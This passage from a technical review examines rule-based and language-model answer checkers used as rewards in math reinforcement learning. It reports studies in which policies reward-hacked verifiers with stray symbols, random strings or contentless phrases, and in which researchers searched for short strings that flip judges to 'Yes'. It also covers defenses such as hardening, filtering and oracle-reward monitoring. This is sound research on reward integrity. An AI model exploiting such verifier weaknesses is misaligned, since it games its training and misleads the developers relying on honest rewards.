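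If SymPy can't parse one of the strings, math_equal catches the error and rejects the answer. The training log then contains an ordinary zero, with no sign that the checker never compared the answers.

### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

Measuring how often such faults occur requires answers already known to be right or wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) produced them by altering reference answers, so nobody had to judge each case. Putting a period after an answer or writing a fraction in unreduced form doesn't change its meaning, so a rejection is a false negative. Adding 1 to an answer makes it wrong, so an acceptance is a false positive.

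Xin applied 43 such rewrites to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. About 3,000 of the references came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in those datasets. Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one for LaTeX (the default) and one for plain expressions only. The third was the string normalizer from DeepSeek-Math. The fourth was a cascade much like math_equal, which compares strings, then numbers with a tolerance of 0.0001, then expressions in SymPy.

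Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle. The last column below uses Xin's counts to include the other forms, so that all four checkers are scored on the same 31,266 equivalent variants.

| Checker | Accepted, claimed forms | Returned a verdict, claimed forms | Accepted, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normalizer | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
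| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but each checker was scored only on the answer forms it is claimed to handle, and these differ. The normalizer ranks first because it wasn't tested on sets or unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. On the same inputs, the normalizer and the cascade score about equally, and the gap between the best and worst scores is slightly larger than Xin reports. The choice of configuration still matters a great deal, since the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the variants.

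The second column separates crashes from rejections. The cascade accepted every equivalent variant it could parse. It crashed on the other 12.7%, which included every set and every unreduced fraction. An auditor who counted crashes as rejections would also count wrong answers that the checker couldn't parse as correctly rejected. Crashes and rejections both give the policy zero reward, but a programmer needs to tell them apart because crashes require a better parser and mistaken rejections require a better comparison.

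Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration and 74.1% of those of the plain one. Both accepted `\frac{1}{2}` and rejected the same code followed by a period. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, which are easy to fix, rather than difficult LaTeX. The test may exaggerate this because half of the variants (15,704 of 31,266) were changes of whitespace or punctuation, which would make up a large share of the failures even if the checker handled every form equally badly. The default configuration rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation variants and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. The period at the end of a sentence also normally comes after the box, so a checker that extracts boxed answers would seldom include it.

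Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce the variants in equal proportions. Without the generated references, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade accepted slightly more than the normalizer. The audit is therefore more useful for finding which forms make a checker fail than for estimating how many correct answers it rejects in training.

Xin's test of 1,287 answers that were off by one also confirms how the tolerance works. The cascade accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest, while the other three checkers rejected all 1,287. The cascade's average false-positive rate of 16.0% on this test depends on the share of references that large, and would be zero on a dataset of small integers.

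### Error rates on real solutions

Huang and colleagues measured how often checkers reject answers that models actually give. They had models of different strength solve 1,000 problems from each of four training sets: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. GPT-4o's labels served as the ground truth. On a sample of 1,000 answers, these labels agreed closely with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

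The table shows recall, the share of correct answers accepted, for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the models. Verl is a widely used training framework with its own checker.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

Precision was about 99% or higher in every case. Huang and colleagues give the average recall as 86%, which matches the average for Verl's checker alone. The twelve recall figures in the table average about 90%, and Math-Verify's average is 93%. A developer who uses Math-Verify should expect it to reject about one correct answer in 20 on each of the first three datasets and about one in eight on Skywork-OR1.

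Recall also depends on which model wrote the answers. Across the datasets, Math-Verify accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from the two models trained for long reasoning, and a larger share of those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems that only strong models solve, which tend to have complicated answers. If they are right, a checker's false-negative rate will rise during training as the policy begins to solve such problems. But they compared different models, which may also differ in how they write answers, rather than following one model as it improved.

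The most widely quoted figure is from Xu and colleagues, who estimated that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four solutions to each problem in Big-Math and graded them with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training frameworks. It rejected about 226,000 solutions that had a boxed answer. Two language models then checked these, and both judged about 87,000 of them correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on only one.

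Of the 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier rejected, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. This is not the false-negative rate, which is the share of all correct answers that the checker rejected. There were four solutions to each of about 251,000 problems, or roughly a million in total. If nearly all had a boxed answer, Prime Verifier accepted about 775,000. Assuming these were correct, it rejected 87,000 of 862,000 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 10%. If a fifth of the solutions had no boxed answer, the rate was about 13%. Both estimates are close to what Huang and colleagues found.

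The share of rejections that are wrong also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the checker rejects 90 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes. If a weak model gets 300 right, the checker rejects 30 correct answers and 700 wrong ones, so only 4% are mistakes. Xin nevertheless cites another paper for reported "false-negative rates near 38%", which is probably the same number at second hand. Researchers who put 38% into a formula that corrects rewards for false negatives would correct far too much.

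Xu and colleagues also sorted the false negatives by cause. The most common was ordinary language in the reference or the answer. For example, one problem asks which is right more often, a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference is a full sentence about the stopped clock, and the model answered "stopped". Formatting was the second most common cause, and differences of notation, such as intervals and inequalities, were the third. More than half of the rejected answers to problems from Chinese school exams were correct. The order of causes fits poorly with Xin's emphasis on stray punctuation, but Xin rewrote mostly short symbolic answers, and no rewriting rule would turn the sentence about the clock into "stopped".

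### What rejected answers do to training

Under GRPO, a false negative can make a correct solution less likely. If two of eight rollouts are correct and the checker accepts only one, the accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 instead of +1.73, and the rejected one gets −0.38. If only one rollout is correct and the checker rejects it, every reward in the group is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

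The second case matters most on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the checker rejects correct answers at random with probability $f$, a group of eight has no accepted answer with probability

$$(1 - p(1 - f))^8.$$

At a success rate of 10%, this is 43% with a perfect checker, 49% if the checker rejects 14% of correct answers, and 61% if it rejects 40%. But real checkers reject correct answers more often on some problems than on others. A checker that can't match "stopped" with a sentence about a stopped clock will reject that answer every time, so the policy will get no credit on that problem however good it becomes.

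To measure how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Prime Verifier on 5,000 hard problems from Big-Math. They used eight rollouts per problem and made 12 passes through the data. Language models judged the same rollouts afterwards, without influencing the training. On average, about 20% of the rollouts at each step were correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. By the end, Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct rollout on 46.7% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

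Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout in 50% of the groups, while the language models found none in 35%. So about three in ten of the groups in which Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong contained a correct answer. The gap narrowed later, as the policy solved more problems several times per group.

These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary run, because Xu and colleagues chose problems with low pass rates and had computed at least some of those pass rates with the same checker. Some problems therefore looked hard only because the checker kept rejecting the right answer. Selecting problems by low pass rate can favor those that a checker handles worst.

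Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning. They assume that with correct rewards the policy's success rate rises at every step but never doubles in a single step. Under that assumption, they show that each step moves the policy further in KL divergence with correct rewards than with false negatives. But a larger step isn't necessarily better, so the training runs are stronger evidence than the theorem.

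### A second opinion on rejected answers

If rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, one remedy is to recheck the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues built TinyV for this purpose by fine-tuning a small general language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong. Some were real rejections by Prime Verifier, and others were artificial variants written by a larger model. TinyV runs only when Prime Verifier has rejected an answer. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the rejected answer as input, and outputs only "True" or "False".

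They then repeated the Big-Math runs from their comparison with DeepScaleR, adding TinyV to Prime Verifier. Accuracy rose faster and in most cases finished higher, as the table shows.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-check answers | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
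| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain is on the 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, which the researchers chose because Prime Verifier had made mistakes on them. Across the other three tests, the general model gained only 0.2 points on average and the specialized model 1.6. The AMC scores correspond to 83 problems with one answer each, so the specialized model's five-point gain there amounts to four problems. There is therefore good evidence that training without TinyV ends at a lower score on answers that rules handle badly, but only weak evidence that it does on ordinary tests. A language model graded the answers to the hard-to-check problems. If it tends to accept the same wrong answers as TinyV, whose training labels also came from language models, part of the gain on those problems isn't real.

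TinyV added only about 6% to the time per training step, because it is small, gives a one-word verdict and runs only on answers that the rules reject. Xu and colleagues also tried a version that writes out an analysis before its verdict. It performed about as well, but the whole run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

Huang and colleagues used the same arrangement, a hybrid checker, in their own training runs. The second model examines only answers that the rules reject, so it can't catch wrong answers that the rules accept, and every wrong answer it accepts adds a false positive.

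## Language-model verifiers and the wrong answers they accept

A language-model verifier can accept a correct answer in a form that no rule covers. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a small model converted 45° to radians and accepted it as a match for π/4. But these verifiers also accept some answers with no mathematical content, and a policy can learn to give those instead of solving problems.

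### What a verifier reads and returns

To use a language model as a verifier, a developer prompts it with the reference answer, the policy's answer and usually the problem, and asks whether the two answers agree. The policy's answer can be the whole solution or just the final answer extracted from it. The training program searches the verifier's reply for a verdict, such as "Yes" or a boxed 1, and converts it into a reward.

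Some developers prompt a general model to act as the verifier, while others train a model on examples of correct verdicts. Huang and colleagues call a verifier generative if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and discriminative if it gives the verdict at once. The discriminative verifiers in their study belong to xVerify, a family of trained language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. When a verifier gives its verdict at once, the reward depends on the difference between its scores for "No" and "Yes" as the next word, as Li, Wu and Liu (2025) describe in *AdvJudge-Zero*. If "Yes" scores higher, the policy gets its reward.

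Developers can use a verifier alone or combine it with rules in a hybrid checker, which corrects some of a small model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, without further training. Alone, it accepted an average of 76% of correct answers, partly because its reasoning led to wrong verdicts on easy cases. The rule-based checker Math-Verify accepted 93% alone, and the two together accepted 96%.

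### Accuracy on fixed sets of answers

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers across subjects using 3,989 university-level and competition problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, answered the problems, and experts labeled 45% of its answers correct, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been right 55% of the time.

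The researchers gave each verifier the extracted answer and let it write at most eight tokens. The 9-billion-parameter xVerify was right 89.07% of the time overall, including 96.48% in chemistry, 91.78% in physics and 89.16% in biology. Each subject had about 1,000 problems, so its accuracy in mathematics must have been roughly 79%. Trained verifiers were generally more accurate than general models, accepting fewer wrong answers but missing more correct ones. The eight-token limit works against verifiers that reason before giving a verdict, and some of them produced no valid verdict.

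Huang and colleagues also tested how well models could recognize the correct answers among those that Math-Verify had rejected. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 49% of these correct answers, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. The figures were 86% and 90% for general-verifier, a model of the same size trained for the task, and 78% and 90% for the 3-billion-parameter xVerify.

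A verifier's accuracy can drop sharply on harder problems. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, had three models answer the 250 hard-to-check problems that Xu and colleagues collected. general-verifier accepted 49.5% of the correct answers and 6.3% of the wrong ones. On Huang and colleagues' four datasets, it accepted an average of 97% of the correct answers.

Tao and colleagues also tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that gives each solution a score instead of a verdict. With a minimum score of 1 for acceptance, it accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. With a minimum of 7, it accepted 62.4% of the correct answers and 18.1% of the wrong ones. No threshold they tried brought the false-positive rate close to the near-zero rates of rule-based checkers.

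### Training with a hybrid checker

Huang and colleagues then used these checkers to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO. They used 1,024 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They took the best checkpoint from each run and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. The model averaged 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with Math-Verify alone, and 57.3% after training with a hybrid of Math-Verify and the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The hybrid added 25.7% to the training time.

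More than a third of the 2.3-point gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 15.3% to 20.4%, an increase of about one and a half problems out of 30. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so some of the gain could be chance. But with a second dataset, Skywork-OR1, a hybrid with general-verifier also scored higher than rules alone, at 60.6% compared with 58.7%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the small verifier to improve it. They collected answers from a stronger model, had GPT-4o judge them, and trained the verifier on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the verifier's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They expected the better verifier to produce a better policy.

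At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's solutions to 1,000 training problems and compared this oracle reward with the training reward. The two stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the training reward surged while the oracle reward fell steeply and accuracy on the tests collapsed. The run's best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely above rules alone, and that score doesn't reflect the checkpoints where accuracy collapsed.

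Most of the answers that fooled the verifier were either a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was a stray symbol. In its written reasoning, the verifier treated the symbol as a set containing 0.3 and concluded that the answers were equal. It apparently filled in the missing answer from the reference.

On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards also diverged, at about step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5%, more than three points below the score from training with rules alone. On a dataset of general science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4% before training. A policy trained with general-verifier in the hybrid instead scored 45.0%.

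Fine-tuning may not be the only reason this verifier failed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the untrained verifier's prompt left out the problem and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the problem but not that instruction, and the published examples from the hacked run use this second prompt. The prompt can't be the full explanation, because the other trained verifiers were also given the problem and the policy didn't hack them.

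### Testing verifiers with meaningless answers

Huang and colleagues tested how easily a policy could fool each verifier by replacing the answers to 471 DeepScaleR problems with 13 kinds of worthless text, such as symbols, random characters and bare claims to be correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted 12.3% of these answers on average before fine-tuning and 18.8% after it. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of answers of one kind. The two xVerify models accepted 0.1% and 0.4% on average, and neither accepted more than 1.1% of any kind.

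Larger models usually accepted fewer wrong answers, but size did not guarantee a low rate. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of the same size specialized in mathematics, accepted 12.0%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when one of their own training runs collapsed. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, usually a phrase that announced a solution without giving one. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same two-word phrase.

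Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten such contentless responses on five sets of problems, two of which were not mathematical. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict or taking a majority of several verdicts didn't reliably help. Using several different judges may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the combined votes of nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

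Qwen2.5-72B accepted about two thirds of the worthless responses in Zhao and colleagues' test but only 1.2% in Huang and colleagues'. The two tests used different responses, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. Huang and colleagues' prompt for general models omitted the problem and explicitly mentioned nonsense. Zhao and colleagues found that judges accepted worthless responses much less often when the prompt left out the problem, possibly because a judge given both the problem and the reference answer partly assesses whether those two fit together. A false-positive rate for a language model therefore describes the model together with its prompt. Leaving out the problem also removes the information needed to check whether the question required a particular unit or form.

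GPT-4o supplied the oracle reward in Huang and colleagues' training experiment, so its own errors matter. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted some punctuation-only responses up to 35% of the time. It still detected the hacking, but it may have understated how far the true reward had fallen.

### Whether a direct verdict protects the verifier

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without written reasoning. They argue that a false statement in an answer can misdirect written reasoning, so a verifier that doesn't produce any is harder to mislead. They also suggest that training only on verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Their comparison can't separate these explanations because the only discriminative verifiers it included, the two xVerify models, had also been trained only on verdicts.

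The results of Li, Wu and Liu count against the first explanation. They tested six general models as judges and searched for short, ordinary-looking strings that changed the verdict from "No" to "Yes". The judges gave the verdict as their first word, so there was no reasoning for a string to steer. When a string replaced the whole response, 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset had at least one string that worked on more than 90% of the problems.

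This is a worst case, because the search produced hundreds of strings for some combinations and only one had to succeed. A typical string worked on about 30% of problems. When Li, Wu and Liu added the strings to the end of a genuine wrong solution, Llama-3.2-3B accepted it 27.5% of the time and the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time. Even so, giving a verdict without reasoning clearly isn't enough to make a judge safe, so xVerify's robustness more likely comes from how its developers trained it. But training for the task doesn't guarantee robustness either, since Omni-Judge, a trained verifier for mathematics, accepted 58.1% of the wrong solutions with a string added.

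Li, Wu and Liu also tested whether a policy would find such weaknesses by itself. They trained policies with GRPO, using a direct verdict from Qwen3-30B as the reward, and didn't show the policies any of the strings. Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of the ten on GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi add that most of the collapsed runs on MATH settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Since runs with the same judge and data ended differently, a single successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

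Huang and colleagues trained one policy with xVerify in the hybrid checker. The training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's oracle reward by more than 0.004, and the run ended at step 550 with 21.7% on AIME 2024. This was the best AIME score among their DeepScaleR runs, but it was only 1.3 points, or less than half a problem, above the hybrid with the untrained verifier. The score had also dropped from 18.6% to 16.2% between steps 300 and 400, so a difference of this size may be due to chance. xVerify clearly resisted hacking in this run, but the run gives little evidence that its greater accuracy made the policy better at mathematics.

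### Retraining the verifier

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix their judge by training it on examples of worthless answers. They started with 160,000 labeled answers that other researchers had used to train a verifier. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these sentences wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples and named the resulting verifier Master-RM.

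The verifier trained with the added data almost never accepted the ten test responses, none of which appeared in that data. It also still graded ordinary answers well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 against human verdicts on 500 answers. Some of the improvement came from the original 160,000 training examples, which alone cut Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of worthless responses from 9.0% to 0.1% on one of the five problem sets. The added examples mattered more on a set of open questions, where they reduced the acceptance of blank responses from 11.5% to 0.1%. A 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data still accepted 3.9% of the blank responses there.

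Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning instead made their verifier easier to fool. The training answers all came from a strong model trying to solve the problem, so the verifier was probably trained on very few worthless ones. It also wrote out its reasoning. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

Master-RM was still vulnerable to new strings. When Li, Wu and Liu submitted their strings as the whole response, Master-RM accepted at least one on between 2% and 10% of problems, depending on the dataset. None worked when they added it to a genuine wrong solution.

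Li, Wu and Liu also used their strings to train judges to reject them. Each judge's training set had 10,000 examples, half to accept and half to reject, and the examples to reject included both the strings and realistic wrong answers. For Qwen3-30B, the false-positive rate on strings of the kind used in training fell from 99.4% to 3.7%. Omni-Judge was harder to fix. When they sampled its training strings at random, its false-positive rate on strings found with other model families stayed at about 32%. That rate fell to 10.0% only when they chose training strings of nine different types, and the rate on 3,954 newly found strings was still 12.3%.

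With the hardened Qwen3-30B as the judge, none of the ten MATH runs or ten GSM8K runs collapsed, and the policies solved 19.0% of problems, compared with 15.4% under the original judge. With the original judge, five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten GSM8K runs had collapsed. If hardening had no effect, all five MATH collapses would occur in runs with the original judge less than 2% of the time. The GSM8K evidence is weaker, since the same would happen with all three collapses about 10% of the time. Li, Wu and Liu report a much stronger result for both datasets (p < 0.001), but their test ranks the runs by a score instead of counting collapses.

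Filtering is a simpler defense, but it doesn't work for every judge. Removing all strings with special symbols or words such as "answer" reduced Omni-Judge's false-positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also caused false positives. Hardening covers only the weaknesses that researchers have found, and training can lead a policy to exploit others. Li, Wu and Liu also saw reward hacking when they used general-verifier as the reward, although it had wrongly accepted hardly any of their strings.

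### Letting a rule limit a learned reward

HERO, a method from Tao and colleagues, uses a rule to sort rollouts into accepted and rejected, and a reward model only to rank the rollouts within each group. It rescales the reward model's scores to between $-\alpha$ and $+\alpha$ for rejected rollouts and between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$ for accepted ones. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, the two rollouts ending in 3/8 on the coin problem get 0.95 and 1.05, and the six wrong ones get between −0.05 and 0.05. Even if the reward model gives a wrong rollout its highest score, that rollout's reward stays far below those of the correct ones.

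The method also produces a training signal when the rule gives every rollout the same verdict, a case ordinary GRPO can't learn from. Tao and colleagues compared HERO with its two components, training Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems each time. The table shows average scores on four ordinary tests and on two tests with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Rules only | HERO |
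|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Ordinary | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Ordinary | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead shrank when the training problems were hard to check, the case where developers most need an alternative to rules. After training on those problems with rules alone, the model scored 47.4% on ordinary tests, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues explain that the rule accepts few answers to such problems, and they acknowledge that HERO depends on a reasonably accurate rule. A correct rollout that the rule rejects still gets a reward of at most 0.05.

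The rule also can't limit the reward model's influence when the rule rejects all eight rollouts. If the training program divides by the standard deviation, as in the GRPO formula, the small range of rewards doesn't keep the advantages small. With eight evenly spaced scores, the rollout that the reward model scores highest gets an advantage of +1.53, close to the +1.73 that a correct rollout got in the original coin example. The policy could then learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly on every problem that the policy can't solve.

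HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this weight too, because it multiplies all rewards for a problem equally, so it shouldn't change the advantages. Yet Tao and colleagues report that the weighting raised the average on ordinary tests from 60.8% to 62.0%. Either their software doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or the gain was due to chance.

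HERO needs more computation than a hybrid checker, because a 7-billion-parameter reward model has to score every rollout, not just the rejected ones. Developers must also choose the range. On easily checked problems, 0.05 worked best, and increasing it to 0.2 reduced the ordinary score from 62.0% to 59.4%, only about a point above rules alone. On a mixture of easy and hard problems, 0.1 worked best.

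### Why accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide

The next table combines Huang and colleagues' measurements for their DeepScaleR runs. Precision and recall are for the whole hybrid checker, averaged over the four fixed sets. The fourth column gives the average for the verifier alone on the 13 kinds of worthless answers.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Worthless answers accepted | AIME 2024 after training | Hacked |
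|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify only | 99% | 93% | Not tested | 15.3% | No |
| With untrained verifier | 98% | 96% | 12.3% | 20.4% | No |
| With fine-tuned verifier | 98% | 97% | 18.8% | 17.8% | Yes |
| With general-verifier | 99% | 99% | 7.7% | 18.4% | No |
| With xVerify (3B) | 99% | 98% | 0.4% | 21.7% | No |

The fine-tuned verifier scores as well as the untrained one or slightly better on precision and recall, and these scores give no sign that its run would collapse. The fixed sets consist of answers from a strong model that was trying to solve the problems. They contain few or no stray symbols or random strings, so a verifier could accept all answers of that kind and still score well.

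Training changes which answers the verifier judges. A worthless answer may be rare at first, but if the verifier accepts it on a problem where the other seven rollouts fail, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the policy then produces more answers like it. A test on a fixed set weights each mistake by how common it was when the researchers collected the answers, but training can make a rare mistake common.

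A verifier's measured error rates can also change without any hacking. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. That verifier had no reference answer, which probably made it more vulnerable to convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests on fixed sets may understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

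Testing with worthless answers is more informative, and in the table the policy hacked the verifier that accepted the most of them. But it did not hack the untrained verifier, which accepted 12.3%, perhaps because, as Huang and colleagues suggest, the policy was too weak to find the verifier's faults. A stronger policy or a longer run might have found them. The policy did not hack general-verifier in their runs either, but it did in those of Li, Wu and Liu.

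Developers therefore need to keep checking the verifier during training, as Huang and colleagues did by comparing the training reward with an oracle reward at each checkpoint. A hybrid checker should also allow a warning that takes less work. The program can record whether the rules or the verifier gave each reward, and the rules almost never accept a meaningless answer. If the verifier's share of the rewards suddenly rises, developers should read the answers it is accepting.

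## What random checker errors do to learning

A checker error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A checker with random errors rejects correct answers at one fixed rate and accepts wrong answers at another, regardless of the problem or how the policy writes the answer. Real checkers' errors aren't random in this sense, because they depend on the form of the answer. But researchers can add random errors to correct verdicts in any amount, and the mathematics is simple enough to predict how those errors should affect learning.

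### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

In the coin example, two of the eight rollouts are correct. The table shows how GRPO's advantages change if the checker makes one mistake. The last column is the average advantage of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones.

| Checker's verdicts | Two correct rollouts | Six wrong rollouts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Both +1.73 | All −0.58 | 2.31 |
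| One correct rollout rejected | +2.65 and −0.38 | All −0.38 | 1.51 |
| One wrong rollout accepted | Both +1.29 | One +1.29, five −0.77 | 1.72 |

After the false positive, both correct solutions still gain, but one wrong solution gains as much as each of them. Either mistake narrows the gap between correct and wrong solutions, but the update still favors correct ones on average.

### How J measures the remaining signal

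Write FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong answer earns it with probability FPR. If $r^*$ is the reward that a perfect checker would give and $r$ is the reward that the policy receives, one formula covers both cases:

$$E[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\,r^*$$

The factor in parentheses is Youden's J, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that decides by coin toss or accepts everything has a J of 0.

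Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the first term, because every rollout's expected reward contains it. If FPR is 10% and FNR is 20%, J is 0.7. In the coin group, the expected reward is then 0.8 for each correct rollout and 0.1 for each wrong one, and the expected mean is 0.275. The expected rewards differ from that mean by +0.525 and −0.175, which are 0.7 times the +0.75 and −0.25 that a perfect checker would give.

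GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. In a large group, if the checker accepts a share $q$ of the rollouts, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and the gap is $J/\sigma$. Two checkers with the same $J$ can therefore produce different gaps. Suppose $J$ is 0.7 and the policy solves a problem 25% of the time. A checker that rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones leaves 80% of the gap that an error-free checker would produce. A checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones leaves only 61%. If the policy solves the problem 75% of the time, the two percentages are reversed. False positives therefore shrink the gap more than false negatives do on problems that the policy mostly fails, and less on problems that it mostly solves.

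### J for two checkers on MATH-500

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, counted the errors two checkers made on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. A rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives. A language-model verifier made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. Divided by 500, the rates are 10.4% and 0% for the rule-based checker and 16.2% and 33.6% for the verifier. Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats these percentages. With them, the formula gives a J of 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the verifier.

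But calculating J requires the error rates among correct and wrong answers separately, not shares of all 500. Cai and colleagues report that this model scored 52% on MATH-500 before training. If 260 of the 500 answers were correct, the rules rejected 20% of the correct answers, and their J was 0.80. On the same assumption, the verifier rejected 31% of the correct answers and accepted 70% of the wrong ones, so its J was about −0.01. Whatever the number of correct answers, the verifier's J could not be above 0.04.

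A verifier this poor is useless as a reward, at least on these answers. It may have done poorly because it didn't see the reference answer, since Cai and colleagues list only the problem and the solution as its input. In one case, it accepted an empty box from the policy when the correct answer was −50. When they used a language-model verifier as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over six tests rose from 25.2% to 29.6%, compared with 41.1% with rule-based rewards. Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 12.6% to 8.7%.

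### Whether noise changes the speed or the result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors should do over a whole training run. They treat each problem separately and sort its possible solutions into a few types, each of them either right or wrong. They also assume large groups and small updates. If the policy solves the problem with probability $p$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, then in the simplest case, with one right type and one wrong type, $p$ changes at the rate

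$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive when $p$ is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether $p$ tends to rise or fall. If J is positive, $p$ rises toward 1. If J is zero, $p$ has no tendency to rise or fall. If J is negative, $p$ falls toward 0 because the checker rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

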